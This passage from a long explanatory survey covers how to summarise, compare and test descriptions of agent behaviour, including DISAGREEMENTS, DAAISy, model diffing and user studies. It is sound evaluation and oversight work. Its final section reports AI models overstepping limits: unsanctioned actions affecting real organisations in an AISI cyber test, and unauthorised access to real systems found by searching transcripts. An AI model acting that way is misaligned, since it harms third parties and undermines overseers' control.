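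The timeline shows that the agent first spent a long time sorting out permissions and tools, often with the operator's help. It then alternated between building benchmarks and testing its method, and finished by writing and reviewing its paper. Writing and self-review took about three quarters of the tokens in the analysis. Only two outputs had the label "hypothesising", and 56 had the label "reflecting".

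Only two outputs are labelled "hypothesising", but Pilditch and colleagues rightly treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. Each output has only one label, so an idea that came up during debugging would count as debugging. The labels also cover only the main agent, which passed the work to a sub-agent in both "hypothesising" outputs. A sub-agent's tokens count towards the phase in which the main agent launched it, whatever the sub-agent then did. The people who ran the original evaluation also found that agents produced thorough negative results rather than new ideas, which supports the view that this agent hardly looked for new ideas.

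To see how the agents worked together, the researchers traced files that one agent had written and another later read. They found 922 such cases, two thirds of them in the folder for the paper, but the purpose of 558 was unclear. Opening a file doesn't prove that an agent used what was in it, so these records are most useful for finding exchanges to read in full.

### How the analyst's choices affect the result

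Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysts have a lot of freedom when they use language models to study transcripts. They can choose which model assigns the labels, how to word them, which unit to count and which statistics to use. Researchers call this a "garden of forking paths", because a series of reasonable choices can lead to a finding that other reasonable choices would not have produced.

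The figures in a summary can depend heavily on whether a person or a model labels the steps. In the 56 steps that Zhao and colleagues checked by hand, the person found planning in 20% and the model found it in 39%. The unit of counting matters just as much. The person found the agent carrying out an action in 73% of steps, but because a step can have several labels, this label makes up only 35% of all labels. A summary could accurately report either figure, but the two would give readers quite different impressions.

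Definitions are another source of disagreement. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, points out that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A detailed definition helps a model label sycophancy consistently, but someone still has to choose that definition.

Transect limits this freedom by having the analyst define the labels in a file that applies to every run of the same kind of test. It stores the instructions and answers behind each label and can check whether renaming a category changes the results. It can also label a run several times. When it labelled the long run described above five times, about 82% of outputs received the same label each time.

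All five passes used Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agent, so they would agree even on a mistake the model makes consistently. Pilditch and colleagues stress that only a comparison with something like independent human labels can show whether the labels are correct. An analyst could settle the definitions on half of the runs, apply them unchanged to the other half, and have a person label a random sample from that second half without seeing the model's labels. The sample should include steps the model left unlabelled, because checking only labelled steps would not reveal what it missed.

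## Summarising the difference between two agents

Someone choosing between two self-driving cars could watch five clips of each, selected by HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that picks moments when the choice of action matters most. The two sets might look almost the same. Amitai and Amir point out that two competent agents are likely to rate the same moments as important and act alike in them. For example, the clips might show both cars braking for a pedestrian, and the viewer would learn nothing about the ordinary situations in which they differ.

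Two agents are hard to compare when their clips show different situations. If one car merges in heavy rain and the other overtakes a lorry, the viewer can't tell what either would have done in the other's situation. A contrastive summary shows both agents in the same situations, chosen because the agents act differently in them.

### Finding where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs two agents in one simulator. It calls one the Leader and the other the Disagreer.

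1. The Leader plays. In every state, the algorithm checks which action the Disagreer would take.
2. If the two actions differ, the algorithm saves the state and lets the Disagreer act on its own from there for *h* states.
3. It resets the simulator to the saved state, and the Leader carries on until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, it pairs each of the Disagreer's detours with what the Leader did over the same number of states.
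5. It scores each pair by how far apart the agents ended up, and builds a summary from the highest-scoring pairs.
6. It swaps the agents' roles and repeats the process to make a second summary.

To keep the clips varied, the algorithm doesn't allow two that start or end in the same state or share more than a few states. It also drops a pair if the agents' paths meet again just before the end.

The score uses the agents' Q-values, which may be on different scales, so the algorithm first converts each agent's values to a range from 0 to 1:

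Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there. The algorithm adds the two agents' values to get V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s), and the score is

importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

where s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach after *h* steps.

Amitai and Amir also considered scoring the moment of disagreement itself, by how strongly each agent preferred its own action to the other's. But each agent can rate the other's choice as poor even when both end up in the same place, as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right.

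### Two cars that differ only at exits

Suppose cars A and B drive identically except at motorway exits, and the most important moments for both are emergency stops. HIGHLIGHTS then produces two indistinguishable summaries. DISAGREEMENTS selects only the exits, because that is where the cars act differently.

At the exit for their destination, A takes the slip road and B drives past. A's Q-values range from −100 to 100 and B's from 0 to 50 (all the numbers here are invented). On the slip road, A's best Q-value is 80, which converts to 0.9, and B's is 40, which converts to 0.8. On the motorway beyond the exit, A's best Q-value is −20, which converts to 0.4, and B's is 15, which converts to 0.3. The table gives the totals for this exit and two others, with A's rating first in each sum.

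| What happens | Where A ends up | Where B ends up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B misses the exit for the destination | 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The cars take different slip roads to the same street | 0.85 + 0.70 = 1.55 | 0.80 + 0.72 = 1.52 | 0.03 |
| A leaves for a quiet road and B stays on the fast one | 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 | 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50 | 0.00 |

A one-clip summary would show the missed exit, which is the right choice for someone who wants the more competent car. The second disagreement doesn't matter, and its score is close to zero. But the third also scores zero, even though the cars rate the roads in opposite ways, because adding their ratings cancels the difference. A customer who wants a car that suits them might learn most from the third clip.

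Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for differences of this third kind. They keep a disagreement only if both agents are confident in their choices, rate the starting state about equally, and rate their own end states about equally. The last condition holds at the third exit, where each car rates its own position at 0.9, but fails at the first, where A rates its own position at 0.9 and B rates its own at 0.3.

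Their experiments also show that the number of disagreements between two agents is a poor measure of how much their preferences differ. In 1,000 simulated drives, two cars trained for the same time on the same rewards disagreed up to 2,910 times, and the method classed none of these as differences in preference. A cautious car and the one with the strongest reward for making progress disagreed slightly less often, 2,756 times, but the method classed 927 of these as differences in preference.

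### What people learned from the clips

Amitai and Amir tested DISAGREEMENTS against HIGHLIGHTS on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The strongest of their three agents averaged 110,000 points. An agent that saw less of the oncoming traffic averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. The researchers recruited 74 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one kind of summary. Participants compared every pair of agents and earned 10 cents each time they picked the better one.

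People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS on all three pairs. The paper shows the success rates only in a chart, but for right-or-wrong answers the reported effect size equals the gap between the two groups' rates. The gap was about 49 percentage points for pairs that included the strongest agent, and 24 points for the two weaker agents. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the strongest agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it hopping between logs.

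These gaps are large, but the choice of clips may not explain all of them. Everyone watched two videos of five clips each. Each HIGHLIGHTS video showed one agent, while each DISAGREEMENTS video showed both, so the DISAGREEMENTS group saw each agent in ten clips instead of five. The DISAGREEMENTS videos also ran more slowly. A fairer comparison would show both agents side by side in states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. The ranking of the two weaker agents is also uncertain, because each average comes from only ten games.

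The second study, with 45 people, was much less favourable to DISAGREEMENTS. Participants saw both kinds of summary for cars on a busy motorway and judged which car showed more of a given trait. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS in one of the two comparisons, mostly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of a car that had learned to keep its distance showed it, by chance, in the other car's preferred lane, the right-hand one. In the other comparison, they did somewhat but not significantly worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question. They had no clear preference between the methods.

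### Deciding whether to accept an update

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how people decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. The agent collected coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected its moves, and the system offered an updated agent that could be better or worse. One group watched clips of both versions on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no clips and received every update automatically. The analysis covered 280 people.

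When an update made the agent worse, people judged its overall performance correctly 72.7% of the time if they saw the most contrasting board and 42.0% of the time if they saw the corrected board again. People who saw the corrected board again were better at judging whether a good update had helped on that board (89.8% against 77.7%). The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so their satisfaction ratings would not have shown which clips led to worse decisions.

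The researchers could find the most contrasting board because they knew the correct scoring rule and could run both versions on many boards. One extreme board can also mislead. An update that helps a little on 17 boards and fails badly on one might be better on average, but the clip would show only the failure.

Contrast seems to help less when people want to predict what one agent will do. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, had 51 people use decision trees to predict a character's moves in a maze. The participants had first memorised a simple rule followed by another character, Alice. A complete tree gave all of the first character's moves, while a contrastive tree gave only those that differed from Alice's. The contrastive trees never led to significantly faster or more accurate predictions, even when they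 were half the size of the complete ones. People were slower with them when both trees were large or when the contrastive tree was the larger one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort. A difference summary therefore suits people choosing between agents better than people learning to work with one.

### How the choice of Leader affects the result

The Leader determines which states the comparison covers. If car B always misses an exit, a run led by B will never reach the streets beyond it, so the comparison will miss any disagreement there. Letting A lead fixes this if A takes the exit. Neither run will show how the cars differ on roads that both avoid.

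Comparisons based on recorded runs have the same weakness, because the recorded situations may not be ones that a given model would get itself into. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared 100 language models on 500 recorded runs of household tasks in a text-based game, all produced by two of the models. They calculated how likely every model was to take each recorded action, and treated models with similar patterns of likelihoods as similar agents. This saves running each model on the tasks. They also prove a limit on the error caused by using recorded situations, but the limit grows with the length of the runs.

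The method was checked by running eight models and measuring directly how much their behaviour differed. With recordings from all eight, the method ranked the pairs in almost the same order as the direct measurement (a rank correlation of 0.95). With recordings from only two, the correlation was 0.88, although this version also removed a restriction on the format of the actions. The order is more trustworthy than the estimated distances, which were typically 7.5 times too large. Someone still has to compare the agents' runs to find out what they do differently, because a distance doesn't describe that.

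### Checking only what may have changed

When an agent is updated, a user who had an accurate list of its actions' requirements and effects needs to know which entries are now out of date. Running the agent interrogation algorithm again would find them, but it would also retest everything that stayed the same. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents DAAISy, a method that starts from the old list and a few recordings of the changed agent.

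One example is a rover that used to need at least half a battery to collect a rock sample and now needs a full one. Mission planners who don't know this could send it out and get too few samples.

DAAISy first looks for new abilities. If the rover had collected a sample with its battery nearly empty, the recording would contradict the old condition, and DAAISy would mark that condition as suspect.

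Lost abilities are harder to find because a recording of successful actions doesn't show what the agent can no longer do. DAAISy therefore needs recordings in which the agent reached its goal in the fewest possible steps. It compares each recording with the shortest plan for the same task under the old list. If the old plan is shorter, the agent has probably lost an ability. For example, a half-charged rover next to a rock could collect the sample in one step under the old list, but in the recording it recharges first. The recording differs from the old plan at the plan's first action, "collect sample", so DAAISy marks every condition and effect of that action as suspect.

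It then tests only the suspect details, ruling out wrong versions as the interrogation algorithm does. Here, it could place the rover next to the rock with half a battery and have it try to collect the sample. The attempt would fail, which would rule out the old condition.

The researchers tested DAAISy on six standard planning problems, using one recording of ten actions for each. They created the "old" lists by randomly altering the correct ones. The table shows the average number of queries when half of the details had changed.

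| Problem | Details in the list | Interrogation from scratch | DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 36 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Satellite | 50 | 34 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

DAAISy used 57% to 81% fewer queries than interrogation from scratch needed to reach the same accuracy. With more queries, interrogation from scratch gets every detail right. DAAISy leaves a detail unchanged unless a recording suggests that it has changed. When more than half of the details had changed, DAAISy got at least 70% right in five of the six problems. A user who kept the old list and asked nothing would get 50% of the details right if half had changed.

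The remaining errors are old statements that the user has no reason to doubt. More varied recordings would expose more of them, and after a major update it may be safer to start from scratch. Nayyar and colleagues don't work out when to do so. DAAISy also assumes that actions have fixed results, that the agent's full state is visible and that the vocabulary hasn't changed. *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) extends the idea to changes that happen during learning.

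### Comparing versions of a language model

Researchers can compare two language models by scoring them on fixed traits, such as those of Zhao and colleagues. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, instead looked for whatever differences appeared in the models' answers. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users, had another language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped similar descriptions into claims. They then tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

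Each claim was scored on frequency, the share of prompts where the behaviour appeared, and accuracy, the share of those prompts where the claim picked out the right model. The two scores can differ widely. For one model trained on risky financial advice, the claim that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. A reader who saw only the accuracy might think the model gave such advice all the time.

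The method found that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's. But the method missed a model's hidden assumption that its users were women, because the assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers to the prompts used. The choice of prompts limits this kind of comparison much as the choice of Leader limits DISAGREEMENTS. The tests also covered single answers, but differences between agents may appear only after many steps.

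*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares full runs of an agent before and after reinforcement learning. On 100 tasks, the trained version passed 18 that the earlier one had failed, and failed one that the earlier one had passed. It also explored more and made more tool errors (8.8 per run, up from 5.9). Someone who pays per tool call or gives the agent access to important files would want to know about the errors as well as the higher score.

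### Faults that both agents share

DISAGREEMENTS records only states in which the agents choose different actions. If two cars both fail to slow down for cyclists, no clip will show it. A buyer could correctly pick the better car and still not know that neither is safe. An update check has the same gap, because a fault present in both versions isn't a change. On 81 of the 100 tasks in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, the two versions had the same result, and the counts of changed results don't show how many of those tasks both versions failed. Anyone who uses a difference summary to choose an agent should also read a separate summary of that agent.

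## Testing whether a summary is true and useful

A tester has to check separately whether a summary's statements are true of the agent and whether people can do something better after reading them. "The agent moves Link around the grid" is true but helps nobody, because it applies to every agent that plays the Zelda-like game, including one that presses keys at random. A false summary can still help a little. If an agent fetches the key before fighting in 92% of games, readers who believe that it "always" does so will be right in those games and unprepared for the rest.

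### Counting true claims and missing patterns

Admoni and colleagues calculated precision and recall from experts' judgements, but a tester can use any good evidence about the agent:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the summary

recall = known patterns covered / all known patterns

Suppose a summary makes ten claims about the agent that plays Link, and the recordings support eight of them. Its precision is 8/10 = 0.80. The tester also has a list of nine patterns in the agent's play, and the summary covers six, so its recall is 6/9 = 0.67. The eight true claims cover only six patterns because two of them ("it goes to the key first" and "it leaves Ganon until later") describe the same pattern, and a third describes a habit that isn't on the list.

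Both figures depend on how the tester counts. Splitting two of the true claims into three parts each would give 12 supported claims out of 14 and raise precision to 0.86 without adding anything to the summary. Testers should decide how to split claims before checking them. They should also consider how serious each error is, since a false claim that the agent never walks into Ganon matters more than one about which way it usually turns.

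Ten claims are enough to judge this summary, but not the method that produced it, because a score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a long-run precision anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.94.

Experts can write the list of known patterns after watching the agent, as the graduate students did for SySLLM. Researchers can also train agents to have known priorities, but they can't always tell from the training rewards what an agent will end up doing. Septon and colleagues found that a Pac-Man agent with no special weighting concentrated on ordinary pellets because the maze has so many of them, even though each was worth less than anything else it could eat. They watched several full games by each agent before deciding on the right answers.

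### Checking claims on new runs

Held-out runs are recordings that the tester sets aside before anyone writes the summary. They matter because a writer who looks for enough patterns will find some that occurred by chance. If someone tests 100 habits that an agent doesn't have, about five will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The claim that the agent fetched the key first in 46 of 50 runs can be checked against 50 held-out runs. If the agent does so in 43 of them, the difference could easily be chance. If it does so in only 31, the habit is much less regular than the summary suggests, and the claim should be revised or removed.

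SySLLM's summary of the goal-directed Unlock agent includes the checkable claim that episodes take 15 to 25 steps on average. The measured average over 500 episodes was 20.25 steps, which supports the claim.

Held-out runs should also differ from the original runs in the same ways that real use will. If every run comes from the same ten layouts, a successful check shows only that the claim holds on those layouts. For a language-model agent, holding out whole tasks is safer than holding out a few runs of each task, because repeated attempts at one task may be very similar.

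### Running an explanation as a policy

A computer can test some explanations by following them. The framework that Terra and colleagues published in January 2026 does this in five steps:

1. It records about 10,000 steps of a trained agent and sorts each measurement into levels, such as low, medium and high.
2. For each action, it groups similar states, drops the rarest and keeps the features that all the remaining states in a group share. These features form a condition.
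3. A template turns the conditions into text, such as "I do this action when interference is below medium and throughput is low".
4. Each condition becomes a rule for the action, with a weight equal to the share of matching states in which the agent took that action.
5. The rules then control the system themselves. In each state, they choose the action with the highest total weight, and if no condition matches, they use the nearest one.

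Suppose 100 recorded states in Mountain Car match the condition "low on the left slope and moving left", and the agent accelerated left in 80 of them and right in 20. The condition may appear in the explanations of both actions. The rules would give "accelerate left" as the action, because 0.8 is greater than 0.2.

Terra and colleagues scored the rules on how often they matched the agent's recorded actions and on how well they performed. The table gives some of the results for Mountain Car and for a simulated phone network in which agents tilt the antennas. F1 combines precision and recall for the choice of actions, and 100 is a perfect match.

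| Task | Levels per measurement | F1 | Performance of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 60.9 | Used 69.7% of the time limit |
| Mountain Car | 5 | 86.9 | Used 68.8% of the time limit |
| Mountain Car | 6 | 86.2 | Used 81.7% of the time limit |
| Antennas | 2 | 59.3 | Reward of 10.88 (the agent: 11.08) |
| Antennas | 6, adjusted to raise F1 | 70.7 | Reward of 10.10 |

As with decision trees, good performance doesn't prove that the rules describe the agent. In Mountain Car, the two-level rules performed almost as well as the five-level rules but matched the agent far less closely. Among the antenna rules, those with the highest reward had the lowest F1. Rules can also match most of the agent's actions and still perform badly. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the rules matched about 73% of the agent's actions but kept the pole up for only 17% of the best time. Terra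 and colleagues attributed this to wrong actions in a few critical states.

F1 is therefore the better test of truth here, but it was calculated on the same recordings used to build the explanations. The performance tests also reused random seeds from the recordings, so they started under the same conditions. Held-out runs would probably have given somewhat lower scores.

The framework works because its text already has the form of rules. Terra and colleagues had three language models write the text from the data, but the models left out some of the information. To test a free-form summary this way, someone would first have to translate it into rules, and errors in the translation could lower the score.

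### What each task for readers measures

To find out whether a summary is useful, researchers give people a task and see whether the summary improves their results.

| Task | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Readers can apply the summary to a new situation | Whether they understand its longer-term strategy |
| Choose the better agent | Readers can tell which agent performs better | Why it is better, and where it still fails |
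| Identify the agent from a recording | The summary distinguishes this agent from the others shown | Whether readers noticed more than one telling detail |
| Decide when to take over | Readers know where the agent is likely to fail | What it does the rest of the time |

Prediction scores depend heavily on which situations the tester picks. If an agent moves forward in 70% of them, a reader who always answers "forward" scores 70% without understanding the agent. The best test situations are those where several actions look sensible.

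Choosing the better agent is the task closest to what a buyer does, but a buyer could usually do it immediately from a table of average scores. Amir and Amir hid the scores in their Pac-Man experiment, so people had to judge from the clips. The experiment therefore tests whether clips convey performance, but not whether they would help a buyer who already has the scores.

How hard it is to identify an agent depends on the alternatives, and one of the three in the SySLLM study acted at random.

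A test of when people take over from an agent should penalise both missed failures and needless takeovers. Suppose an agent fails at 10 of 100 moments, and a reader loses 20 points for missing a failure and 1 point for stepping in needlessly. A reader who steps in at nine of the failures and at 20 of the other moments loses 40 points, compared with 200 for never stepping in and 90 for always stepping in. If the test counted only the failures people caught, someone who always stepped in would get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues asked people whether they would take control of a simulated car, but survey answers may differ from what people do with two seconds to react.

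### Adding attention maps to clips

A study can test two parts of a summary at once by giving different groups neither part, one part or both. Huber and colleagues did this with clip selection and saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. They randomly assigned 133 people to four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen at random and two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting on the clips.

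The three Pac-Man agents had different rewards. One played for the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pellets, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Chose the better agent | Score for picking objects |
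|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Without maps, selecting the clips raised correct choices from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 70% (p = 0.014). It also significantly improved scores for picking objects, with or without maps.

The maps added much less. They may have helped people who saw random clips choose the better agent (p = 0.062), but they made almost no difference with selected clips. People who saw random clips were worse at picking objects when they also had maps. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, so their test couldn't detect this drop. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, which is weak evidence of harm but a good reason to look for it.

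Among people who saw selected clips, maps seemed to help them describe strategies in their own words, although this result wasn't significant either (p = 0.088). Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention covered many areas, when it hadn't yet learned where to look.

The answer key could also be wrong, because two of the researchers decided in advance which objects mattered to each agent, based on how they had trained it. An agent rewarded for power pellets may still base its moves mainly on something else, and participants who noticed this would have lost points.

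### Adding the agent's expected rewards

Septon and colleagues used the same four-group design but replaced the maps with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into the different kinds of reward the agent expects:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the kinds of reward c

In the driving game, an agent could earn rewards for speeding up, for changing lanes and for being in the right-hand lane. Bars beside a picture of the road showed how much of each reward the agent expected from each action. A long "change lane" bar for the chosen action suggests that the agent acted mainly for the lane-changing reward. The agent has to learn a separate value for each reward during training, so designers can't add the bars to just any finished agent.

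Participants judged which of two rewards the agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally. The bars significantly improved their answers in both the driving game and Pac-Man. Once they had the bars, choosing states with HIGHLIGHTS instead of at random made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues suggest that HIGHLIGHTS still helped when an agent's priorities were close together. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged this pair correctly 55% of the time with bars and important states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% with random clips alone. In a similar case in Pac-Man, HIGHLIGHTS brought people only up to about the level of guessing. The two groups with it got 30% and 31% right,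 and the other two got 12% and 20%.

The bars also had an advantage in this test, because the question was what the agent valued and the bars came close to displaying the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well. The groups with bars also saw still pictures while the others watched videos, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the bars from that of the format. A test in which people predicted the agent's next move might have had a different result.

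### Describing an agent well but predicting it badly

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of added explanation together in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had no training in AI, and gave each person saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

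The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to choose which of four areas to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described the agent's method. Each explanation covered a single decision, so the study shows how people form a general picture from such explanations without a summary.

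People who saw both maps and bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). But at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people with neither used simple rules, such as assuming the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

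The marking scheme may explain part of this gap. A description earned a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Someone could earn three quarters of the marks with statements that fit almost any competent player. Only the preference for large, healthy targets helps much to predict which of several enemies the agent will attack.

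The bars revealed some surprising behaviour. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, and people who saw the bars predicted this better than those who didn't. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, also noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. This expectation was left over from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked at random. The participants could hardly have learned about it from the agent's moves alone.

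However, people with bars reported significantly more mental effort than people with only maps. Anderson and colleagues point out that averaging over all 14 decisions would have hidden the differences between groups, since each group did best at some decisions. A test should therefore report results for different kinds of situation, as well as an average.

### Why satisfaction ratings are weak evidence

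People's ratings of a summary often don't match how well they do on the test questions. They can rate how clear the summary is, but they can't rate what it leaves out, and they usually don't know whether their answers were correct. In the Pac-Man study by Septon and colleagues, people judged the agents' priorities much better with reward bars than with HIGHLIGHTS clips, yet the average ratings for both were between 5.34 and 5.39. When Huber and colleagues' participants compared agents, selected clips improved their choices but didn't significantly improve their satisfaction. In the SySLLM study, most people preferred text to clips but didn't identify agents significantly better with it.

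Terra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer textual explanations to graphical ones, whatever their expertise, and that textual explanations can lead them to rely too much on AI.

Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people would bother to read a summary and which parts confused them. They should count towards accepting a summary only as a way to choose between two versions that work equally well.

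### What to compare a summary with

A group without a summary shows how much people can work out for themselves. At four of the 14 decisions in Anderson and colleagues' study, at least 75% of the people without explanations correctly predicted what the agent would do. A summary tested only on decisions like those would look successful whatever it contained.

Random clips are the right comparison for a demonstration summary, because they show whether the selection helps. A single random set can be unusually good or bad, so Huber and colleagues made ten sets and gave each participant one. Neither they nor Septon and colleagues included a group that saw nothing, so their results can't show whether random clips are better than no clips.

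Researchers omit plain performance figures more often than any other comparison. Anyone who saw the success rates of the three Unlock agents, for example, could pick the best one without a summary. A fair test would give one group the figures alone and another the figures with the summary. If the two groups do equally well, the summary hasn't helped with that decision.

All the groups should have the same amount of time. Otherwise, people with a summary may do better simply because they spent longer thinking about the agent.

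### Deciding whether to accept a summary

1. Write down the decision the summary should support, the scores it has to reach, and any errors serious enough to rule it out whatever its average.
2. Set aside the held-out runs before anyone writes the summary.
3. Split the summary into separate claims, and rewrite or delete any claim that no recording could contradict.
4. Check every claim on the held-out runs and calculate precision. Reject the summary if it contains a serious error, and correct or delete other false claims.
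5. Compare the summary with the list of known patterns and calculate recall. If a missing pattern matters to the decision, add it and check the new claim on fresh runs.
6. Recruit people like the intended readers and randomly assign them to the summary or to one of the comparison groups. To detect a rise from 50% to 70% correct on a single question, each group needs about 90 people.
7. Give them the task closest to the real decision, with both ordinary and surprising situations, and score their answers before looking at their ratings.
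8. Accept the summary if its claims passed the checks and its readers did better than every comparison group. If performance figures alone work as well, use those instead. If the summary is true but doesn't help, rewrite it and test it on new people.

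## What a summary can and cannot reveal

A summary of enough varied runs can show an agent's habits, its usual strengths, the mistakes it keeps making, and the conditions under which it succeeds, because these all appear many times in the record. If an agent fetched the key before fighting Ganon in 46 of 50 games, a reader has good reason to expect it to do so in the next similar game.

Recurring failures can be just as clear in a summary. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of runs, and the long-run rate in this test could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. AISI had deliberately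 left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A good summary would include both conditions with the count, because the rate may be very different without them.

Even a summary with a suitable vocabulary and no invented claims is limited by its evidence, and gaps in that evidence are often hard to see.

### Behaviour too rare to appear

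If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of all runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing nothing in 50 runs is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. The formula also works in reverse. After *n* runs without an example, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

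p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Runs without an example | Upper bound on the true rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | Almost none |

A summary of 50 test runs would probably omit a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, but if people run the agent 100,000 times a day, that behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

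More runs help only if they resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They point out that it is still necessary to simulate enough conversations and notice the misbehaviour in them. For disallowed content whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

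The replays were less good at predicting exact rates. Overall, they weren't significantly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They underestimated one kind of misbehaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking, by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which is a concern for anyone who summarises simulated runs. Each replay covers only a single reply, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for long agent runs.

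Noticing the event can be difficult too. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

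A general summary of 481 million transcripts would almost certainly leave out four events. The best remedy is to search separately for each kind of event that would matter, however rare. Before relying on a search, the tester can plant known examples in the transcripts and see how many the search finds.

A search can't find behaviour that hasn't happened yet, but a tester may be able to estimate how likely it is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted output, even when the model didn't produce one. Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

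The most dangerous queries in a large deployment may not appear in a small test, so the researchers extrapolate. They convert each query's probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

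The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same mix as real ones, and the forecasts can change depending on which queries the test includes. Most of the experiments calculated the probability of a fixed piece of text, which is quick, but with an agent, a tester might have to repeat each whole task many times to estimate such small probabilities.

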